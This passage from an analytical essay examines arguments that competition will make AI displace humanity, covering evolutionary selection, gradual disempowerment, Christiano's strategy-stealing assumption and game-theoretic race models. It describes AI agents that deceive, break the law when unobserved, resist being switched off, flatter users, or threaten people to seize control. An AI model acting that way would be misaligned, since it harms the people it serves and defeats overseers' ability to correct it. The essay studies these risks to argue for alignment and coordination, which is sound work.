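Here *z* measures the trait in each individual, such as an AI agent's willingness to deceive, *w* is the number of successors that individual leaves, and bars mark averages. The covariance is positive if agents that are more deceptive leave more successors. The last term covers any change between an agent and its successors, such as when developers train the new version to be more honest. Deception becomes more common only if the two terms add up to more than zero. Developers can therefore resist it by choosing which agents to copy and by correcting each new version.

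Hendrycks expects competition to overwhelm such efforts. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also break the law when it is profitable, so they will tend to earn more and other companies will copy them. Agents that are hard to switch off will also outlast those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish in the biologist's sense, which doesn't require ill will. For example, male lions that kill other males' cubs leave more offspring, and these killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths.

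These agents would think much faster than the people competing with them. Hendrycks assumes processors are a million times faster than neurons, which he considers conservative, so a machine could have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person has. A much smaller advantage might be enough to outcompete people. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum essay, uses player ratings from the video game Dota 2 as an example. It roughly estimates that each extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning. The best players are about 12,000 points above average, which would give them odds of more than 6,500 to 1 in an ordinary match.

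Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the better one still benefits from concentrating on what it does best. But this does not guarantee anyone a living wage. If companies can copy AI workers cheaply, human wages could fall below the price of food.

The forecast seems plausible for a market in which companies compete without restraint, but it gives less support to the claim that AI will displace people whatever anyone does. Hendrycks notes that global coordination could thwart natural selection among AIs, though it would have to be unprecedented. People also do much of the selecting, as they did when they bred dogs from wolves. But buyers select for what they can see, so an agent that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. Similarly, rewarding a model in training for answers that people believe can teach it to tell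 them what they want to hear. Alignment researchers already work on this problem, and Hendrycks wants more such work. He recommends designing AI agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Losing influence to machines that obey

People could lose their influence even if every machine did as it was told. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies depend on people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less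 responsive to them.

AI that worked better and more cheaply than people would weaken all these ties. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that relied on human soldiers and planners would fall behind one that used machines. Income would go to the AI's owners, and taxes would come from AI companies. Police forces and armies would no longer include people who might refuse an order. In the milder version of this future, people remain wealthy but a growing share of the economy serves purposes other than theirs. In the harsher version, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

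The government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. In *On Inevitability* (2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti imagines officials wondering why they should keep supporting people who can neither strike nor rebel. He thinks no law or institution could restrain those officials for long, and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues still see room for taxes on AI, faster democratic procedures and rules that require human oversight. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

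Scenarios in which people lose their influence to AI may underestimate how long institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway stayed democratic after it became a major oil producer, although it was already a democracy and still needed its people as workers and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. A country with mass unemployment might be unable to keep building data centres, or its voters might halt AI development while they still had the power.

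If Kulveit and colleagues are right, aligning each system with its owner's wishes is not enough to keep people in charge, though it may still be necessary. They propose, among other things, developing AI delegates that would represent ordinary people faithfully and keep pace with the other machines, but a delegate with goals of its own would be worse than none. They also call for research on how to align whole societies of people and machines, which would make the alignment problem much broader. Part of the danger they describe is that obedient systems would mostly serve the goals of companies and governments.

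### Whether aligned AI has to lose to unaligned AI

Hendrycks's law-abiding agents lose to their rivals because their rules restrict what they can do, as Vinge had predicted. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the aligned side may be able to keep up, based on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from the theory of games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

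Christiano applies the idea to a world where people with aligned AI control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. If the unaligned AI gains influence by investing, inventing or building factories, people can have their own AI do the same and keep the proceeds. Building on an argument by Jessica Taylor, he imagines people splitting into 99 groups, each as large and as effective as the unaligned AI. By symmetry, each group should on average end up with as much influence as the unaligned AI, so people as a whole keep their 99%. They don't have to decide in advance how to use this influence, because money, energy and knowledge are useful for almost any purpose.

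The same reasoning implies that a bad starting position would persist. If unaligned systems held 99% of resources when the competition began, people could expect to keep only 1%.

An alignment tax breaks the symmetry, and its effect depends greatly on whether people pay it once or every year. If aligning their AI costs people a tenth of their resources at the outset and nothing afterwards, their share falls from 99% to 98.9% and stays there. A tax on growth compounds. If aligned resources grow at a yearly rate *a* and unaligned resources at a rate *u*, the ratio of aligned to unaligned resources after *t* years is

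99 × [(1 + *a*) / (1 + *u*)]ᵗ

| Yearly growth, unaligned | Yearly growth, aligned | Aligned share after 20 years | After 50 years | Years until the shares are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 503 |
| 10% | 5% | 97.5% | 90.6% | 99 |
| 100% | 90% | 97.3% | 88.4% | 90 |
| 100% | 50% | 24% | 0.006% | 16 |

At growth rates like those of the fastest-growing economies of recent decades, people would keep their majority of resources for centuries despite a small alignment tax, and researchers could use that time to reduce the tax. But if AI made it possible to double resources every year and alignment halved the growth rate, people would lose their majority in 16 years.

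The majority could also act before then. Christiano observes that a large coalition need not copy a minority's harmful strategy when it can stop the minority from using it. Confiscating a quarter of the unaligned systems' holdings every year would keep the shares constant in the last row of the table, and a yearly levy of under 1% would be enough in the first row. For either policy, people would have to know which systems were unaligned and prevent other countries from sheltering them.

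Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He treats it as a useful approximation and looks for ways it could fail, including these:

- People may not know how to align capable AI at all, in which case they cannot copy a strategy that depends on having it. Christiano thinks this is the most important failure.
- People need food, clean air and a living ecosystem. An AI could threaten them with an engineered plague, and the same threat would mean little to the AI.
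- An aligned system takes its goals from people, so an opponent can redirect it by manipulating them. It may also be easier to persuade people to adopt a simple ideology than to share more complex values.
- A minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. A majority that wants the world to survive cannot copy that threat, or take other risks that a reckless opponent would accept.
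- Unaligned AIs may be able to state their goals precisely and agree on a compromise between them, while the 99 human groups quarrel.
- People want to enjoy some of what they own. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to long-term influence while unaligned AI devotes everything, their share of that influence falls from 99% to about 91%.
- Values may drift from one generation to the next, and institutions may come to pursue purposes of their own.

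A surprise attack is another problem. If an unaligned AI planned a single overwhelming strike, people could copy the plan only by striking first, and to do that they would have to know the AI existed.

Several of these failures are serious, but people could work on most of them. The alignment tax is not fixed either. Regulation could require safety measures from every developer, so that careful ones no longer lose ground by taking them. If Grace is right that customers prefer systems that pursue their goals less relentlessly, some kinds of alignment might even help a product sell. Aligned AI is certain to lose only if nobody learns to build it, so competition is a poor reason to stop working on alignment.

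### People who would welcome replacement

Like Moravec and Sutton, Daniel Faggella, the founder of an AI market research firm, welcomes machine successors. He has built a small movement around Moravec's phrase "worthy successor", which he defines in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". Faggella also organised an invite-only symposium on the idea, where the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. On Faggella's podcast, in The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design.

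There is a serious moral case for this view. Parents accept that their children will succeed them and will want different things. It is hard to see why a mind should matter less because it runs on silicon, and people have often been wrong about whose interests count. Successors that had richer lives than ours and could survive where we cannot might be better heirs to the universe than endless generations of people like us.

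The image of an AI that fills the universe with paperclips may also be a caricature. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that this image explains much of the belief that a future run by unaligned AI would be nearly worthless. *Paperclips can't fight back* argues that AIs with many different ultimate goals would still have reason to spread intelligence through the universe and to preserve individuality. If so, an unaligned AI might create something of value without intending to, though that would do little to console the people it displaced.

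The forecast that AI will win doesn't support the view that it should. The lancet liver fluke is a very successful competitor. It takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both, but nobody thinks this success makes the fluke admirable. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* accepts that machines even slightly better than people would take control from them, and concludes that people should refuse to build such machines.

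Hendrycks adds that unrestrained evolution would be bad for the AIs too. Animals devote enormous resources to claws, shells and toxins that leave their species no better off, and generous individuals tend to lose out when others exploit them. A population of AIs shaped by the same pressures might live in perpetual conflict. So anyone who hopes for a successor kinder or happier than we are has a strong reason not to let competition determine what replaces us.

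Faggella seems to concede this in his own project. His podcast asks how people should "define and create" a worthy successor, according to the programme notes to The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, even though the word "subsequently" in his definition suggests that moral value will follow from capability. Anyone who wants to create a successor that meets a definition has to work out how to give an AI the intended values, which is the alignment problem with a different target.

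Christiano has asked which unaligned AIs people should be willing to give control of the world to. By his demanding test, an AI is a good successor only if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the future under the successor must be worth at least 90% as much as the future under aligned AI.

He also separates the question of whether an AI can suffer or flourish, and so deserves decent treatment, from the question of whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. Discussions of succession often confuse the two. Rees's condition, that the machines be conscious, concerns the first question, but the long-term future depends mostly on the second. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still make a terrible ruler. Christiano thinks a corporation is as good a comparison for AI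 as the more common one, a child, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit. Such a system might also be better than people at seeming human, so sympathy alone would make it hard to resist.

Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He guessed that the value of what unaligned AIs achieved in pursuing their own goals might offset about a quarter of the expected loss from failing at alignment, which would leave most of the loss in place. He said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. Even with a successor he believed to be good, he would strongly prefer an aligned AI, because people could still hand over control later but may never get it back once they have.

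Forethought, a research organisation, makes a more careful case for eventually letting AIs that are good at ethical reflection make decisions. It argues that if objective values exist, people should want to follow them, and if they don't, reflective AIs would develop an improved version of human values. But this argument depends on the AIs being aligned and reflective enough, so it cannot justify neglecting alignment either.

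Sutton's doubt that people could agree on universal values is a good objection to one company writing its own values into every future mind. But it doesn't justify giving up on alignment, because an AI that nobody has tried to align still acquires tendencies from its training data and from the commercial uses its developers train it for. Developers could try to build systems that leave people free to keep disagreeing. Someone who cares only about total happiness in the universe may be unsure which kind of AI would produce more of it, but most people have a simpler reason to want alignment, because they also want themselves and their children to survive.

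### A rival from another star

In one version of the overtaking argument, the "someone else" is an extraterrestrial civilisation. If we never build superintelligence, aliens who have built it will eventually arrive, and we will be defenceless.

In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues estimated that we could meet "grabby" aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Grabby aliens are civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others from arising there. The researchers fitted their model to the date of humanity's appearance, the number of unlikely steps in the history of life on Earth, and the absence of any such civilisation from our sky. The estimate rests on very little data, since we know of only one planet with life.

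Even the shortest figure gives almost no reason to hurry. The volume a civilisation can occupy grows with the cube of the time it spends expanding. If we started a century late and met our neighbours after 200 million years, we would lose about 3 × 100 ÷ 200,000,000 of that volume, or 0.00015%. If value is proportional to volume, waiting the extra century would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a permanent disaster by more than about two in a million. Hendrycks gives much the same answer to people who want AI to spread through the cosmos. He reckons that they would lose at most a few galaxies for each year of delay, whereas they would lose everything in a disaster.

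Even if the aliens are much closer than the model suggests, hurrying would probably not help. Stars differ in age by billions of years, so a neighbouring civilisation would most likely be millions of years ahead of or behind us, and gaining a few decades would hardly ever decide which side was stronger. A superintelligence we had failed to control would also have no particular reason to defend us.

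### From "eventually" to "now"

The same mistake about time appears in versions of the argument that concern only Earth. Borretti points out that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, over which almost anything will happen. Humans may well not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, but that doesn't mean anyone should build superintelligence today, any more than a person who will die someday has a reason to die this afternoon. He suggests attaching a number of years to the word, so that someone who thinks superintelligence is certain within a decade would call it "10-inevitable". That much stronger claim needs evidence about particular companies, governments and chip supplies, which general reasoning about evolution cannot provide.

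The long-term trends people cite to show that machines will succeed us are also compatible with other outcomes. Borretti notes that they support equally well the prediction that people will upload their minds to computers or enhance themselves. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize may be right that somebody will eventually automate all human work. But a delay of a few decades could change which systems enter the competition, which laws apply to them and how large the alignment tax is by then. In the table of growth rates above, such differences shift the date when people lose their majority by centuries.

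If superintelligence really were certain to arrive within ten years, though, its goals would be among the few things people could still influence, so alignment would matter more than ever unless it were impossible. Borretti thinks this reasoning already influences AI safety researchers too much. In his view, they assume there must be a safe way to build superintelligence because they believe it is inevitable, and they keep looking for that way when they should be trying to prevent superintelligence.

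## Models of a single decision to race or hold back

In the break-even example, the chance that a rival builds superintelligence was a fixed number. But the rival's leaders are presumably making the same calculation about us. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations like this, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. A game theorist lists the players, what each can do and how much each values every possible outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

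Game theory can test the part of the overtaking argument that says racing is the best choice for a self-interested company or country. It cannot show that anyone has valued the outcomes correctly. The conclusion can change from everyone racing to nobody racing as the assumed prize shrinks and the assumed risk of disaster grows. So the models are mainly useful for working out what a person has to believe for racing to make sense. The models below treat the race as a single decision, while others, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let developers change speed from moment to moment.

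### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who say that nobody can risk stopping usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is our payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, racing gives us 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing gives us 2 instead of 0. So racing is better for us whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both sides race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each side would gain by breaking it. This is essentially why Aschenbrenner calls a treaty "fanciful".

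In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the choice about AI looks more like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| We race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, we now get 3 from racing instead of 5, so we have no reason to exploit their restraint. If the rival races, we would still rather race and get 1 than hold back and get 0. Both sides holding back is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both sides racing. Which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do.

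Suppose we think the rival will hold back with probability *a*, and we take the numbers literally. Holding back is worth 5*a* to us and racing is worth 3*a* + (1 − *a*), so we should hold back if *a* is more than a third. In the prisoner's dilemma, we should race even if we are certain the rival will hold back.

The two games call for different policies. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma have to change the payoffs, for example by threatening sanctions against anyone who races. In a trust dilemma, it may be enough to let each side see that the other is keeping its word.

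### How much safety racing teams give up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which nobody can decline to build AI. The teams choose only how careful to be. The model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability that chance sets anywhere between 0 and *m*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first.
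- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If *m* is large, the most skilled team will usually win, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If *m* is small, the team that takes the most risks is likely to win.

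Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same problem and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, imagine that one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/*m*. Winning is worth *s* on average, while letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains ε*se*/*m*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. The teams are in equilibrium when the gain equals the cost:

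*se*/*m* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *m*/(*ne*)

If this formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by taking fewer precautions.

With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%. If two teams are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), they each choose a safety level of 1, and the risk is zero.

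Armstrong and colleagues found that better information made the race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *m* = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
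| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When all teams know each other's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own to just below *s* − Δ. That is not worth doing if *s* − Δ is less than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without being overtaken. Between bitter enemies (*e* = 1), this limit equals the leader's margin. Two teams are on average a third of the capability range apart, so the average risk in that case is 67%.

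This result supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a country with a long lead has time to be careful. It also implies that halving the enmity would improve safety as much as doubling the lead.

The finding about ignorance is less useful as advice. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to agree on a slower pace, because each has to be able to check that the other is complying. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that this problem cannot arise in their model, because the teams choose only once. In a model where two firms keep adjusting their speed, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, according to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

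Two other assumptions matter more for the overtaking argument. The first is that someone always builds the AI, so the model can't be used to judge whether anyone should. The second is that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly, so alignment is only a matter of effort. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even the most patient team may be unable to achieve a high *s*.

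### When one dilemma turns into the other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than losing to the bitterest enemy. Later models allow it to be worse. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), for instance, a disaster harms each player beyond the loss of the prize. If that harm is great enough, a country may not want to race even if racing would go unpunished.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, shows where the change happens. Two countries each choose between a careful programme and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. A careful country has a chance *x*, less than a half, of beating an accelerating one.

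If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 1/2 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (1/2 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. Suppose winning is worth 10 (*A*), losing is worth 2 (*B*) and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a hasty one (*x*). The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so if *c* is above 2, each country does better to hold back when the other does. Despite its title, the report by Abraham and colleagues also makes the prisoner's dilemma conditional. It says the United States and China are in one if they both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, similarly concludes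 that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI is certain to arrive, whereas *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay by a philosophy teacher, considers a world where both sides can decline to build superintelligence. The essay responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argues that deterrence cannot work as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear weapon and never fire it, but for people worried about losing control, building a superintelligence is equivalent to firing it. If a rival secretly builds an aligned one, nobody else has time to respond. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

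The essay's arithmetic gives a lower figure for most people. Let the present situation be worth 0, victory *W* and disaster −*D*, and let *p* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is less than 0 if

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

Ash's figure of 50% is right for someone who thinks disaster would be exactly as bad as victory would be good. If they think disaster would be nine times as bad, the game becomes a trust dilemma at a 10% risk, and if they think it would be 99 times as bad, at a 1% risk.

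These ratios are disputable. One commenter on the essay points out that the winner might gain the resources of the whole reachable universe, which some people would want as much as they fear extinction. An ageing leader might also hope that superintelligence would cure old age, and could die while waiting for it. If *W* equals *D*, the choice is still a prisoner's dilemma at a 40% risk of disaster.

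The formula does not include how bad defeat would be, so dread of a rival's victory gives us no reason to race if we are sure the rival has stopped. But the worse defeat would be, the more confident we need to be that the rival will hold back before we do the same. Suppose that *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and *p* = 0.2, and that the two sides have equal chances if both build. We should then hold back once we are at least 44% confident that the rival will if defeat is worth −1, but we need to be 71% confident if it is worth −5. So the prospect of a terrible Chinese victory is a reason to demand better verification, but it does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

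Both the RAND model and the forum essay assume that a second racer adds no danger once the first has started, which guarantees that racing is the best response to a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, or if the loser's AI could also escape control, holding back may be the better choice even against a rival who races.

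### How the case for racing can undermine itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that arguments like Aschenbrenner's depend on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires the technology to improve very suddenly, since otherwise rivals could keep pace, and to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

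If American superintelligence could disarm China, then China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. A cyberattack or conventional strike on data centres or chip factories might look less dangerous to China than permanent defeat. The United States has no satisfactory way to avoid this danger. China might not attack if it doesn't realise what is at stake, but in that case it isn't racing and the United States has no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but satellites, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. China might also hold off because it believes it can win the race itself, but the two countries would then be so close that neither had time for safety. Keeping Chinese spies out would protect the American lead but give China a stronger motive to attack.

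*Loss of control.* Losing control of such a system would be a catastrophe for its builder too. A decisive advantage also makes that loss more likely, because the sudden progress that produced the advantage would leave little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail.

*Concentration of power.* The few people in control of the system could also use it against other Americans. A race would require speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight.

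Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the country it leaves behind gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. An agreement could therefore be worthwhile even if inspectors missed many violations.

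This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that states want only to survive. If a country wants only security, winning the race gives it nothing it wouldn't have if nobody raced, so even a small risk of disaster makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint. A government that also wanted to dominate others or become enormously rich might still prefer to race alone. Supporters of racing generally say they want to win for security, so Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against them. It is less useful for predicting how a Chinese or American leader with greater ambitions would behave.

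Restraint also has to be mutual. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so building is the safer choice. An agreement would help by reducing the chance that China builds it. If inspections brought that chance down to 5%, the same cautious government should hold back.

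Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections. They cite research finding that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology is not yet part of everyday economic life. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be useful to the economy. This seems too optimistic. The companies most likely to build superintelligence make their money by selling the general-purpose models they develop along the way, and they train and run those models on similar chips. Inspectors might easily find a large data centre but struggle to tell whether the work inside it was permitted. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that spreading training across many sites, or finding more efficient methods, would make inspection harder still.

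### Whether victory would be worth the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach their trust dilemma from the prisoner's dilemma in three steps, and each step changes one payoff.

They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because they think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Alignment would remove only one of several independent risks. An aligned system could still help someone seize power, for example, or provoke a preventive war. Speed also makes safety research less effective. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a developer who is under too much pressure to stop when a model fails them.

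This change makes the prisoner's dilemma more tragic but does not remove it. Racing alone is still worth 4 and mutual restraint only 3. So they then question the prize and lower the value of racing alone to 3. Imagine that AI progresses through numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to picture some level that gives its owner power over everyone at the level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more likely that a country would need to be far ahead, say at level 30 when its rival is at level 15. They give several reasons to doubt that anyone could get so far ahead:

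- Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took a long time to change the balance of military power. Even a brilliant AI would need factories to turn its designs into weapons.
- Each further advance may require much more computing power than the last, while those behind can learn from the leader's models.
- On a five-level scale of security against theft, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would protect a model from the best-resourced governments. A country that races may therefore be speeding up its rival as well.
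- A rival who was about to lose could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

An intelligence explosion might overcome some of these obstacles, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems were improving themselves. But people would also be most likely to lose control at that point, and a country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage over its rivals.

After these two steps, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3. The last step raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, because countries that cooperate can share safety research and reduce the risk of war. But the cell originally stood for two countries that each chose on its own not to race. It now stands for two countries with a working agreement, which neither can choose alone.

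It is also odd that the dangers of racing lower only the payoff for a mutual race. A country racing alone is in less of a hurry, but it still risks losing control or provoking a preventive attack. If these dangers lowered its payoff by more than one point too, racing alone would fall below 3, and the trust dilemma would follow without any benefits from cooperation. The conclusion may therefore be more robust than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument for it. In all their tables, however, a country whose rival races does better by racing too. They decline to endorse racing in that case, partly because they think extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, a difference their numbers don't reflect.

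### A leader who pauses and a laggard who races

The previous games treat the two sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a leader and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. They argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The seven authors include Dung and two people who work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

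Four quantities determine what each country should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's lead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both countries and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is supposed to represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas one side always wins, so in practice σ measures how much luck affects the result.

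A country that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, while a country that pauses has none. In return, racing adds 0.15 to its capability. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

The four quantities determine which of four "worlds" the countries are in. In Safe Harmony, disaster is so costly that both pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, which is the trust dilemma, either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

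Subversion is the overtaking argument in mathematical form, so it is worth working through an example. Let Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, *W* = 1 and *C* = 2. If both countries pause or both race, the leader wins 88% of the time. If only the laggard races, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's chance falls to 62%. If only the leader races, the gap grows to 0.35 and its chance rises to 97%. Winning after a race is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, and losing to a country that raced is worth −0.15 × 2 = −0.3. The expected payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

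| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does. If it paused it would almost certainly lose anyway, so it has little to protect. The leader knows this, and knows that it will lose 38% of the time if it pauses. It should still pause, because pausing yields 0.51 and racing yields 0.45. Racing would raise its chance of a safe win from 62% to 75%, but would also raise the chance of disaster from about 6% to 15%. This contradicts the overtaking argument, because the rival here will race and may well overtake, and the leader still does better by pausing.

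With the other numbers unchanged, Subversion occurs when *C* is between about 1.35 and 3.56. Below that range both countries race, and above it both pause.

The leader's decision depends heavily on how bad it considers defeat. In the model, the worst possible defeat is worth 0 and the disaster in the example is worth −2. If the leader valued defeat at −1, pausing would be worth 0.19 and racing 0.35, so it should race. Roussel and colleagues rule out this case by limiting *W* to 1. Many supporters of racing would reject that limit because they consider life under a hostile superpower much worse than missing out on a prize.

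A longer lead can make pausing harder or easier. If the two countries were level and *C* were still 2, they would be in a trust dilemma and could both pause. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard would have so little hope that it would race. With a lead of 0.5, it would still race but would win only 3% of the time, so the leader could pause almost without risk. Aschenbrenner's plan for a long American lead makes sense in this last case, provided that the laggard can respond only by racing. Katzke and Futerman warn that a desperate laggard might start a preventive war instead.

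The boundaries between the worlds also depend on other assumptions. For two evenly matched countries, a mutual pause can last if *C* is at least 1.59. That threshold falls to 0.81 if the loser keeps some of the benefits (*W* = 0.7), and to 0.76 if luck plays a larger part (σ = 0.2). The assumed 15% risk matters even more. At a 5% risk the required *C* is 2.93, and at 50% a mutual pause can last even if *C* is zero. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophic outcomes. But those surveys did not compare hurried and careful development, and no such evidence supports the assumption that a country which pauses runs no risk.

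They do not estimate *C* either. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control, but concede that the room for a moratorium still appears limited.

The model's "pause" is also an unusual moratorium, because when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and dominates the other if *W* is 1. The countries are choosing between building carefully and building recklessly, which is close to the choice that Armstrong and colleagues studied. A laggard understandably refuses to pause when pausing means an 88% chance that its rival will rule it.

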